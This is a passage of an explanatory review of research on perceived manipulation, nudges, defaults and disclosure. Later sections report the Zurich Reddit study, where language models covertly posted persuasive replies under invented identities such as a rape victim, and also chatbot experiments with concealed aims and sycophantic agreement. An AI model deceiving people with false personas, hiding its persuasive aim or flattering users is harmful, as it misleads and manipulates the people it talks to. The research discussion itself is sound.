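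The support for Klenk's account is also weaker than it looks. The versions without reasons made the campaign's makers seem more indifferent and more covert, but they didn't make the campaign seem more manipulative. If people call something manipulative because its makers seem indifferent, they should have called these versions manipulative more often. Perhaps people who disliked the campaign gave it worse ratings on several questions. Or the effect may have been too small to find with 100 participants.

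Dekker acknowledges other limits. The participants were a highly educated convenience sample, and only two questions measured whether the campaign bypassed reason. The sponsor made no difference to how manipulative people found the campaign, but few people feel as strongly about an energy supplier as they do about a political party they oppose.

### Seeing manipulation where there is none

People can also believe they were influenced when they weren't. In the working paper *Lay Theories of Manipulation*, Khon, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask why many people believe that marketers and politicians can easily manipulate them, when research shows that persuasion is very hard. Across five studies, people with a stronger drive to make sense of the world tended to see persuasion both where it existed and where it didn't.

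This might happen when, for example, a man comes home with an expensive bottle of wine and doesn't know why he bought it. If he keeps wondering why, "the shop's music put me in the mood" is a more satisfying answer than "I just felt like it", whether or not the music affected him. Being good at making sense of things had the opposite effect from wanting to. In one of the studies, people who were better at this made fewer false detections and had more accurate beliefs about persuasion.

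Khon and colleagues suggest that this suspicion might be an evolutionary adaptation against trickery. That would make sense if overlooking a real trick usually harmed our ancestors more than suspecting an honest person did. But a link between people's motives and their beliefs today can't show how either evolved.

In the fourth study, beliefs in manipulation weakened when people imagined themselves, rather than others, in a situation where someone was trying to persuade them. In the fifth, they weakened when people read concrete rather than abstract descriptions. Both effects appeared only among people with a weak drive to make sense of things, while those with a strong drive remained suspicious.

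Thinking about oneself doesn't necessarily make a person more accurate. Someone who decides "that wouldn't work on me" will make fewer false detections but will also miss more of the influence that does work. The finding can be reconciled with the 2024 experiments, in which a more personal question made manipulation seem more of a threat to freedom. People may readily doubt that a tactic works on them, but see a loss of freedom once somebody tells them that it did.

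Researchers can call a belief a false detection only if they know that the tactic has no effect. That is hard to establish for every individual, because a tactic that has no effect on average could still influence a few people, possibly including the man with the wine.

### Influence that nobody notices

If manipulation is hidden influence, people who report it did not notice it at the time. Susser and his co-authors say that we learn about it only afterwards, if at all. The examples in these studies must therefore be cases that people discovered later or guessed at. A respondent who names subliminal advertising, for instance, can't have noticed the message, so she is probably relying on what she has heard about advertisers. The 45% of examples that came from marketing may reflect its reputation among respondents as much as anything marketers did to them.

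An experiment based on a card trick shows how little people may notice when they are manipulated. The researchers set out a row of cards and asked people to choose one, and 52% took the third from the left, which was easy to reach. Those people underestimated how many others would choose the same card, and they felt just as free as the people who had chosen a different one. Reminding participants that they were making a decision weakened the trick's effect.

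Even the researchers couldn't say which individuals the card's position had influenced, because some people would have taken that card anyway. Respondents face the same problem when they rate how successfully someone manipulated them. To answer correctly, a shopper would need to know what she would have bought if the supermarket had arranged its shelves differently, and she can't learn that from memory. A researcher could compare shoppers in differently arranged shops, but this would only show the average effect across shoppers.

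Self-reports are more useful for other kinds of manipulation. A woman whose friend sulks until she gives in usually knows that he is pressuring her, and someone who has been tricked can describe the trick once she has found out. A manipulator's carelessness is harder to report, because the person he manipulated would have to guess what he cared about when he chose his method.

People can also say what they would object to, even if they have never caught anyone doing it. A woman who says she would mind subliminal messages, even for a drink she likes, is stating a preference about how companies influence her. She may be wrong about how often companies try this or whether it works, but those mistakes undermine her preference only if she objects to the messages because of their effects.

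## The same nudge proposed by one's own party and by the other

Someone who objects to subliminal messages on principle should object to them whoever sends them, but people's objections to governments using psychology seem to depend on which party is in power. When David Cameron's relatively conservative government began applying psychology to public policy in Britain, most of the alarm came from the left, and The Guardian ran the headline "Brits' minds will be controlled without us knowing it". When Barack Obama's relatively liberal government created a similar team in the United States, the alarm came mainly from the right, and a commentator on Fox News called the work "propaganda and mind control".

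Both teams used nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how the options appear, without banning any or changing prices much. The best-known kind is a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. For example, an employer can enroll every new worker in a pension plan and let them opt out.

Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, tested whether people judge nudges by the politics of whoever is using them.

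### Liberal and conservative examples

In the first of their four experiments, 462 American adults read neutral descriptions of five techniques, such as setting a default, prompting people to make a concrete plan, and telling people what others do. The researchers paired most descriptions with a randomly chosen example of a policy that the technique could serve. One person might read that telling people what others do could get more poor families to claim food stamps, and another that it could get more rich people to claim a tax break on investment profits. Other examples promoted school programmes on safe sex or on intelligent design.

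Participants then rated the technique as a general approach to policy, "putting this particular example aside". They said how far they supported and opposed it, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative they found it. The researchers averaged these answers. Liberals rated a technique more favourably after a liberal example, and conservatives after a conservative one. The results were in this direction for all five techniques.

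The second experiment also kept the policy the same. Participants read about a real law that encouraged companies to enrol workers in pension plans automatically. Some read that the Bush administration had enforced it and others that the Obama administration had, both of which were true.

The participants in the last two experiments were working policymakers. One group was senior state and local officials taking a course at Harvard, most of whom held elected or appointed office. The other was mayors whose cities had 108,000 people on average. Both groups rated automatic enrolment after reading either a liberal or a conservative example.

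The table shows how much more favourably people at each end of the political scale rated a nudge when the example or sponsor suited them, in standard deviations:

| Who answered | What varied | Very liberal | Very conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 462 adults | Liberal or conservative goal | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| 355 adults | Obama or Bush administration | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 107 senior officials | Food stamps or tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 |
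| 48 mayors | Safe sex or intelligent design | 0.86 | 1.00 |

Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated these figures by fitting straight lines to everyone's answers. Moderates shifted much less, and the figures don't show how many people went from approving of a technique to disapproving of it.

The first experiment provides the strongest evidence. The second experiment's result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.05), and only after the researchers excluded 73 people who had already heard of the law. With them included, p rises to 0.12, so chance could more easily explain the result. The mayors' result also fell short of the threshold. The policymakers' shifts look larger than the public's, but there were so few policymakers that the difference is only weak evidence that politicians are more partisan about nudges than voters are.

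In the first two experiments, some participants rated a technique with no political cue. They either saw no specific policy or read only that "lawmakers" had enforced the pension law. Their politics had essentially no relation to their ratings (correlations of 0.00 and −0.06). So neither side seems to have an existing dislike of nudging that the political examples simply reveal.

Some people did object on principle. Participants who thought that government should generally leave people alone tended to give lower ratings to techniques described without an example (a correlation of −0.22). When the description included an example, ratings correlated more strongly with participants' opinion of the policy in the example (0.30) than with this belief about government (−0.10).

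### Whether the difference is a bias

Tannenbaum and colleagues think people swap a hard question for an easier one. When asked whether automatic enrolment is an acceptable tool of government, people let their answer be influenced by whether they like food stamps or George Bush, which is easier to judge. If so, their ratings contain a mistake, which they would presumably want to correct if they noticed it.

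A voter could reply that she has made no mistake, because who is using a tool is evidence about how they will use it. A government that can enrol her in a pension without asking could enrol her in something worse. If she trusts only one party's judgement, she has good reason to be warier of defaults set by the other. Her objection is then instrumental, like a worry about residues in processed water.

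Parts of the design count against this reply. The researchers told participants that each technique could serve many policies besides the one in the example, and asked them to set the example aside. In the first experiment, each participant also read both liberal and conservative examples, so the survey showed them that nudges can serve either side. The same person still tended to prefer the techniques whose examples fit their politics.

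In the second experiment, the law and workers' freedom to leave the plan were the same under both presidents. Bush must already have left office, since some participants read that Obama's administration had enforced the law. So liberals had little reason to fear what Bush would do next with defaults, although they could still worry about the next Republican.

But asking people to ignore an example doesn't stop it from being informative. Whether to support a tool "as a general approach to public policy" depends partly on what governments are likely to do with it, and participants had no reason to think the examples were picked at random.

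The published averages of the six answers also don't show which answer changed most, which matters because the voter's reply justifies some changes better than others. It makes sense as a reason to withhold support, but much less sense as a reason to call a default coercive, because a worker can leave the pension plan just as easily whoever is president. Manipulation is a harder case. On Klenk's account, an influence is manipulative if the person using it doesn't care whether it shows people reasons, and voters can sincerely disagree about how much Bush or Obama cared.

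Learning which president had enforced the pension law made no reliable difference to the 73 people who already knew the law. This is weak evidence that the other participants were using the president as a hint about an unfamiliar law. But people who know a subject may also be less prone to bias, and 73 people spread over three versions of the survey are too few to show which explanation is right.

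At least some of the shift is probably an error by the participants' own standards, since they agreed to rate the technique apart from the example and most presumably believed they had. It is unknown how much of the shift is reasonable mistrust. Researchers could investigate this by showing each participant both sponsors side by side and specifying that the law will bind whichever party wins the next election. Anyone who still rated the two sponsors differently would at least be doing so knowingly. Tannenbaum and colleagues recommend side-by-side examples for a different reason, that comparison makes it easier for people to discount irrelevant information.

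Running the experiment with taxes and bans would also help. If a sponsor's identity is evidence of bad intentions, it should count against those tools too. Tannenbaum and colleagues suspect that nudges may be more vulnerable, because people often don't notice a default influencing them and a suspicious voter can imagine the worst.

### Open and hidden influence

People's standards depend on the type of policy as well as on politics. In surveys that Tannenbaum and colleagues cite, people disliked bans and mandates more than defaults, even when the bans served more popular goals. People also distinguish between kinds of nudge.

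Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, asked 2,775 people in the United States and Canada to imagine choosing between two companies, one of which had a programme to help people make better decisions. In one scenario, the company's cafeteria either displayed the nutritional content of all its food, which the survey described as working on conscious thought, or moved the crisps and chocolate somewhere less convenient, which it described as working subconsciously. Each participant read about only one version. Conscious programmes made a company more attractive than subconscious ones in the scenarios about eating, shopping, exercise and investing, but there was no clear difference in the fifth scenario, about productivity at work.

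This result excludes everyone who disagreed with the description. Half of those who read about a hidden influence rated it as more conscious than subconscious, perhaps because anyone can see that the chocolate has moved. When these people are included, the difference in the eating scenario is no longer significant, though it remains in the other three. Across all five scenarios, people who saw an influence as more conscious expected their choices under it to reflect their real preferences better.

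Jung and Mellers (2016), in *American attitudes toward nudges*, compared defaults with information more directly. They asked 800 Americans about five goals and described two ways of pursuing each. For organ donation, for example, the government could make people donors by default when they applied for a driving licence, or it could explain the benefits of becoming one. These are the percentages who supported each version:

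| Goal | Default | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Organ donation | 39 | 82 |
| Paying off credit cards in full | 41 | 82 |
| Medical insurance | 57 | 88 |
| Retirement saving | 57 | 88 |
| Reusing hotel towels | 61 | 82 |

Support for information hardly varied with the goal, but support for defaults varied a good deal, and 51% opposed the organ donation default. People may be thinking about what happens if they overlook the form. A hotel guest who misses the notice about towels has to reuse a towel, whereas a driver who misses the box about organ donation may become a donor against his wishes.

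Conservatism was only weakly related to opposition in an earlier sample of 250 people, and not significantly related to it in this one. That fits what Tannenbaum and colleagues found without political cues. People who thought government generally interferes too much opposed nudges more consistently.

Participants saw defaults as a greater threat to their autonomy than information. They also believed that information was better at helping people make good decisions. Jung and Mellers call this ironic, because nudges that work more automatically tend to change behaviour more. Some of the preference for information may therefore come from a false belief about results. Michaelsen's (2024) review of the field, *Transparency and nudging*, also points out that a default and a leaflet differ in much more than visibility, so a preference for the leaflet need not be a preference for openness.

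### Giving up results for a better method

Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, controlled for beliefs about results by telling people how well each policy worked. They surveyed students in Germany, Israel and the United States. In one survey, the government could improve the nation's diet by making restaurants list their healthiest dishes first, or by offering a phone app with nutritional information about every menu. Students chose between the two policies several times. The share of the population helped by the app stayed the same, while the share helped by the reordered menus varied.

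Between 21% and 37% of students, depending on the country, chose the app even when the menus would help more people. Almost half of them would give up at least 12% in effectiveness to get it. Only 9% to 13% chose the menus even when the app would help more people, and most of the rest picked whichever policy worked better. These figures exclude the 14% to 25% of students who thought the government should not interfere with people's diets at all.

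In another survey, people chose between green labels on healthy food in workplace cafeterias and background music that unconsciously put people off unhealthy food. This time a majority in every country, between 55% and 67%, would choose the labels even if they worked less well. Hardly anyone objected to healthier eating as a goal.

These sacrifices suggest that the students cared about the procedure itself, but some also had concerns about its consequences. Opponents of the music tended to agree that the government should not influence people without their knowledge, and that success would tempt it to try the same thing where there was less consensus about the right choice. The second concern is about what the government might do later, so telling people how well the music works doesn't remove it. About half of those who did not oppose the music shared the worry about manipulation, so people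 can approve of a nudge and still have reservations about it.

A third survey involved a savings plan that put aside 8% of a worker's pay unless she cancelled it. Some students said whether they would join if they had the choice. Others imagined that the government had made employers enrol them, and said whether they would stay.

| | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would join by choice | 74% | 79% | 78% |
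| Would stay if enrolled | 42–55% | 68–70% | 60–65% |
| Disliked the government enrolling people | 53% | 28% | 42% |

The range in the middle row comes from asking the questions in two different orders. Defaults normally increase the number of people in a plan, but here the government's involvement reduced it. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that some students were protesting by refusing something they would otherwise have chosen. If so, they rejected a plan they liked because of how they were enrolled. They might also have taken the government's interest as a sign that the plan was worse than it looked. Leaving an imaginary plan takes no effort, so fewer people would probably leave a real one.

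### Countries, goals and trust

Most large surveys report broad approval of nudges. Lucia Reisch and Cass Sunstein found general support for them in six European countries. Strong majorities in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Australia, among other countries, endorse nudges towards healthier living. Reisch, Sunstein and Julius Rauber titled a later survey *A worldwide consensus on nudging? Not quite, but almost*.

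Approval is an imprecise measure, though, because people who approve of a nudge may just like its goal or expect it to work. Arad and Rubinstein note that when Hagman and co-authors surveyed people in Sweden and the United States, most accepted the nudges but most also found them intrusive. Swedes were more supportive than Americans, and respondents preferred nudges that help the person being nudged, such as those for quitting smoking, to nudges that help others, such as those for recycling.

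The order of the countries depends on which nudge one asks about, so it would be a mistake to rank them by how much they like being nudged. The Israeli students were the least hostile to automatic saving, with 28% against it, but the most hostile to the cafeteria music, with 45% against. The Germans were the most hostile to automatic saving, yet only 35% of them disliked the music. The groups that rated the music were small, and students at one or two universities don't represent a country.

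Trust in government probably explains some of the variation. Jung and Mellers asked their first sample about a government website where people could track their own spending and energy use. People should have liked it because it only provides information, but some didn't trust the government with their data. In Israel and the United States, students were less opposed to the cafeteria music when employers rather than the government introduced it, though in Germany it made no difference. The Israeli and American students may have trusted employers more, or they may have thought that lunch at work is an employer's business and not a government's.

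### Telling people about the default

If people dislike hidden influence, the obvious remedy is to tell them about it. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that nudges "typically work best in the dark", which implies that they would work less well, or not at all, once people knew about them.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested this in *Warning* (2015) with a form on which people say what care they would want if they were dying and too ill to speak. The participants were university alumni and New York Times readers, and their choices were hypothetical. The paper gives the number of participants as both 758 and 1,027. The form had an answer already ticked for each of five treatments, such as dialysis and feeding tubes. The ticked answers favoured prolonging life for some participants and comfort for others.

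Without a warning, 46.9% of answers favoured comfort when that was the default, compared with 30.2% when the default was to prolong life, so the default made a difference of about 17 percentage points. Among people who had read beforehand that the form would contain defaults, the difference was about 10 points. The researchers told the unwarned group about the defaults afterwards and had them fill in a new form with nothing ticked in advance, and a difference of 11 points remained.

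The warning seems to have reduced the default's effect without eliminating it. Participants also learned from it that others had the opposite default, so they had no good reason to take the ticked answer as advice. The remaining 11 points are hard to interpret. Some people may have come to prefer the answer they were given, while others may only have wanted to be consistent with their first form. In either case, their considered answers about how they want to die depended partly on a randomly assigned default.

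In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) concluded from an experiment with real money that telling people about a default did not significantly change its effect. They gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each and asked how much they would give to a climate charity. According to the working-paper version, students with no default gave €1.67 on average, and those who saw a default of €8 gave €3.24. Students who also saw a message about the default gave €2.49 when it said that the default might influence them, €2.92 when it said that the default was meant to encourage higher contributions, and €2.85 when it said both.

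The differences between the groups with a default could easily be due to chance. But with only about 40 students per group, the experiment was too small to rule out a real fall from €3.24 to €2.49, which would be nearly half of the default's effect. The messages didn't make students angrier or more likely to feel that the default threatened their freedom.

Most other experiments had similar results. In his review, Michaelsen found that telling people about a nudge almost never made it less effective. In one exception, the share of people giving part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50%. In several experiments by Paunov and co-authors, disclosure made people more likely to go along with the default. People who had just made a choice under a disclosed default generally didn't feel less free or object more than people who hadn't been told about it.

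Michaelsen doubts that this settles the question. In several studies, about half of participants or fewer could correctly answer simple questions about what they had been told. In another, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had disclosed. The "informed" and "uninformed" groups may therefore have known much the same things. Most of the choices were hypothetical or involved very little money. In many of the real choices, the default was to do extra unpaid work for the researchers, who also decided whether participants got paid, so a clearer request may have been harder to refuse.

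Who set the default may explain why Arad and Rubinstein's students rebelled against it when most people in these experiments did not. A government that enrols people in a savings plan wants them to save, so they can defy it by opting out. Loewenstein and colleagues told participants that they had assigned opposite defaults at random, so participants had no reason to think anyone wanted them to choose a particular option.

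People's opinion of whoever set a default also seems to depend on when they learn about it. Telling them before they choose has had little effect, but in two of the experiments that Michaelsen reviews, people thought worse of whoever set the default when they learned about it only after choosing.

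## Two experiments on users who had not been told

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 of its users saw, to test whether their friends' emotions would affect their own. Unlike the people in the experiments on defaults, these users did not know they were taking part in a study. The public found out in June 2014, when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

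### Fewer happy posts, or fewer sad ones

Facebook's News Feed already showed users only some of their friends' posts, which an algorithm picked as relevant and engaging. For the experiment, Facebook hid more posts. In one group, each post containing a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being missing when the user loaded the feed. In another group, the same applied to posts containing a negative word. Two comparison groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages.

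The researchers then used software to count the emotional words in what users wrote. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and 0.4 more negative words per thousand. People who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand and 0.6 more positive ones. The largest of these effects was a fiftieth of a standard deviation (d = 0.02). Kramer and his co-authors argued that the effects still mattered because, on a site as large as Facebook, even the smallest would correspond to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

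Counting words is also a crude way to measure feelings, because someone whose friends sound gloomy may keep her good news to herself without feeling any worse.

The reaction was much larger than the effect. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* quotes a privacy activist who wondered whether Facebook had "KILLED anyone with their emotion manipulation stunt". The question wasn't absurd, because a tiny average effect could conceal a serious one on a few vulnerable people, but nothing in the results suggests that anyone died. Sunstein argues in *Manipulation* that people were alarmed because they saw that a platform able to make its users sadder or angrier could do so whenever it wanted, which is a worry about future treatment rather than about that week in 2012.

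Others objected to the lack of consent. Kramer and his co-authors wrote that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its rules on human research did not apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In July 2014, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern*. He accepted that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules on research, but was concerned that Facebook might not have respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out.

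The half of the experiment that hid negative posts seems to have cheered users up very slightly, so anyone who minded only that Facebook had made people sad should have had no complaint about that half. Verma's concern applies equally to both halves. Facebook's usual algorithm also filtered the feed before the experiment. A user who missed a friend's good news because that algorithm had ranked it as uninteresting lost exactly as much as one who missed it because of the experiment. A user who minded only the experiment was therefore objecting to Facebook's reason for hiding the post.

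### Hidden machines on a forum for changing minds

Change My View is a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and if a reply makes them reconsider, they award its writer a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted replies written by language models, using accounts that looked like those of ordinary members. They did not tell the members or the moderators.

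The researchers described their method in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each post, the models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model picked the most promising. A researcher checked it for harmful content, and the account typically posted it after about a quarter of an hour. The researchers compared three kinds of AI reply with replies from human members:

| Who wrote the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
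|---|---|---|
| Models that saw only the post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Models that also had a guess at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
| A model trained on replies that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

These rates probably overstate the models' advantage. They cover only 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts replied to, because the researchers discarded posts that were later deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%. That is still well above the human rate, but the human rate includes careless replies. A delta may also mark a small concession that the poster soon forgets.

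The AI wrote many of the comments as invented people. The moderators found accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released and found that 43% claimed a first-person identity, such as a profession, a nationality or an experience. According to the draft, no member ever said they suspected that an AI had written the comments.

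The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators informed members on 26 April in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They wrote that they would have refused permission, and complained that the researchers had switched from arguments based on values, which the university's ethics commission had authorised, to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

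The commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning. But it told the moderators that the risks were minimal and the insights important, so suppressing publication would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then apologised again, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed recommendations the ethics committee made beforehand.

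### What there was to object to

Members of Change My View could hardly object to persuasion itself, since anyone who posts there is requesting arguments, and 137 times they credited one of these comments with changing their view. In a blog post about the moderators' announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the comments "unrequested and undisclosed", though only the second word clearly applies.

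Some critics thought the study had done harm. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell, who feared that members would stop trusting that they were talking to people, and that the forum could not work without that trust. This is a serious objection about consequences, though oddly, much of the harm came from members finding out. A reader of the article replied that the trust had already been misplaced, and that the results were well worth the possible harm.

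The invented identities are harder to defend. Suppose a member softens his view of Black Lives Matter's critics after hearing from a Black man who is one of them. He has taken the man's existence as evidence, but the man was invented. His new opinion may be the same one he would have reached after talking to a real person, but it has less to support it, and he would want to know that. This objection is much weaker against a comment with no invented author. For example, one comment in Jaidka and Ahmed's data defends the seasoning on Costco's roast chicken, and a reader can judge that argument without knowing who made it.

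Members had invited strangers to argue with them, but they had not agreed to take part in research, to have their ethnicity guessed from their last hundred posts and comments, or to have someone record whether they changed their minds. Personalised replies earned deltas about as often as generic ones, so if members object to the guessing, their reason can't be that it made the comments more persuasive.

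The moderators seem to have objected less to members being used for somebody else's purpose than to their being manipulated. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, and called this a more ethical design. OpenAI also used members' arguments for its own ends, presumably without asking each of them, but it did not post anything to them. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the team was happy to help researchers who asked first, but that these researchers had manipulated members rather than simply observing them.

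Finally, the moderators objected to the use of AI itself, calling the forum "a decidedly human space". Their rule banned only undisclosed AI, however, so an open experiment was possible in principle. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) found that a bot widened the range of arguments people made even when it was openly labelled as AI. That study also had a link to the University of Zurich, which helped to fund it. It did not test whether an unlabelled bot could change minds, so it could not have answered the other team's question.

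The Reddit study combined all these grounds for complaint, so we can't tell from the anger it caused how much each one contributed. Experiments that vary one at a time are more informative.

### Objecting to the test but not to the treatment

People may have been angry partly because these were experiments. Suppose a doctor has two approved drugs for the same condition and doesn't know which works better. He could give everyone the first drug, give everyone the second, or assign patients at random and compare the results. Each patient gets one of the two drugs whatever the doctor decides. Yet Michelle Meyer and her co-authors found that people often rate the random comparison as less appropriate than giving everyone either treatment untested. *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer, 2019) argues that hospitals and other organisations often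 have an ethical obligation to run such experiments, because otherwise they can't know what their policies do.

If people do react this way, some of them are probably making a mistake. A patient might take the experiment as a sign that her doctor doesn't know which drug is better, but he would know no more if he gave everyone the same drug, and he would learn less about which one works.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, doubted that the aversion existed. Their research suggested that people dislike an experiment no more than the worst policy in it. For example, suppose half of a group rates policy A at 5 and policy B at 1, and the other half does the reverse. Each policy averages 3. If everyone rates the experiment at 1 because it includes the policy they dislike, it will score below both policies even though nobody minds experiments. They reported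 that a corrected analysis removed the aversion in all seven scenarios they tested, out of nine in the original paper.

In five studies with 1,955 people, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), a team that included Meyer, asked each person about both policies and the experiment. They found that people could object to an experiment even when they approved of giving either policy to everyone, so dislike of the worst policy can't explain those objections.

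Later attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, presented work with Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis that included one close replication and six looser ones. The close replication succeeded, but the looser ones mostly did not, and the team concluded that the aversion was neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the looser versions had changed too much at once. For example, participants rated several hospitals on six questions each instead of judging one doctor's decision, and may have got bored. Some of the six measures still showed the aversion. The safest reading is that some people do object to experiments as such, but small changes in the question can make the objection disappear.

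Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* opens its discussion of this research with the Facebook study. The study is only loosely connected to that research, because Meyer's experiments compare policies that people accept. Most users would probably object if Facebook permanently hid their friends' good news from everyone, and most members of Change My View would object to a bot that posed as a rape survivor for no scientific reason. Dislike of the worst policy in each experiment is enough to explain why people objected to both. The half of the Facebook study that hid negative posts would be a better test, since some people might welcome a more cheerful feed if the company simply introduced one.

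Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* quotes a warning from the 2019 paper that policymakers who expect objections may give up on experiments or run them in secret. The Zurich team had another reason for secrecy, but the moderators would have refused if asked, and that would also have stopped the study.

### The same words with a different label

Researchers can isolate the effect of a machine author more easily by showing everyone the same message and changing only what they say about who wrote it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some read nothing about its author. The arguments raised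 support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers left out people who did not believe the label, the gap grew to 1.8 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063). Older people, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

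Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people have firm opinions, so their experiment was not much like a forum where people come to defend their views. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, came closer to that setting. They had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model presented as either an AI or a human expert. Belief in the theory fell by a similar amount in both cases. However, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed despite people seeing them as AI, not because of it, so the label may make them somewhat less persuasive.

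Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, separated the effect of telling people that a chatbot is a machine from the effect of telling them its purpose. In their experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign, under instructions to use facts and evidence and hide its aim. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same notice along with the chatbot's actual instructions.

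| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label did not change how much the chatbot persuaded people or how manipulative the conversation seemed. Seeing the chatbot's instructions halved its persuasive effect, whereas warnings about a default have rarely weakened the default's effect. People who saw the instructions had talked to the same chatbot as everyone else, but they found the conversation more manipulative and the campaign's methods less acceptable, and they supported stronger penalties against the campaign. The instructions revealed at once the chatbot's aim, its method and the order to conceal the aim, so it isn't clear which of these mattered most.

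A suspected agenda can have a similar effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who were strongly warned about a chatbot's political bias rated it less persuasive (d = −0.31).

These results don't fully apply to Reddit. Nearly everyone in the British experiment, including at least 98% of those who saw no label, already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. Members of Change My View did not know they were talking to an AI, though they knew the comments were meant to persuade them, because the forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the poster's view. A label would have given them new information, but the experiment by Boissin and colleagues suggests that it might not have made the arguments much less convincing to those who read them. However, members could have scrolled past a labelled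 bot, which participants in these experiments could not do.

If that is right, many members would have changed their minds anyway, at least where the comment didn't depend on an invented life story. Their anger would then be less about their new opinions than about who had persuaded them without saying so. Participants in the British experiment reported almost no anger, averaging below 2 on a scale from 1 to 7 in every group. They had signed up for a study, and any disclosure came before the conversation rather than months after it.

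People's opinion of an influence can also change while its effect on them does not. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel, and the chatbot always took their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less (d = −0.11 to −0.18). The banner did not reliably make them less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise.

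## How people rate advertising's effect on themselves and on others

Osman suggested that people can suspect manipulation and still feel free because they doubt that the methods would work on them. Researchers have studied this doubt since the 1980s, mostly by asking people about advertising and the news.

In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), the sociologist W. Phillips Davison proposed that most people who meet a persuasive message in the mass media expect it to affect others more than themselves. He named the effect after those others, the "third persons", as opposed to "me" and "you". Davison also thought that people act on this expectation, so a message can have consequences without persuading anybody. In one of his examples, from the Second World War, Japanese planes dropped leaflets on a unit of Black American soldiers on Iwo Jima, urging them not to risk their lives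 for white men. Davison found no sign that the leaflets had swayed the soldiers, but their commanders withdrew the unit the next day.

A blog post, *The Third Person Effect*, quotes another of Davison's examples. In two surveys in 1945, nearly four out of five respondents said that the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitudes towards Jews in the United States. But in one of those surveys, over half expected other people's attitudes to change. Davison wondered whether people overestimate the effect on others or underestimate the effect on themselves.

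In most later studies, researchers ask two questions, such as "How much does this advertisement influence you?" and "How much does it influence other people?", and use the same scale for both. They then subtract the first answer from the second, so a woman who answers 2 for herself and 4 for others has a gap of 2. A group shows a third-person effect if its average gap is above zero, and a first-person effect if the average is below zero, which means people think they are more influenced than others.

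### Messages people are glad to be moved by

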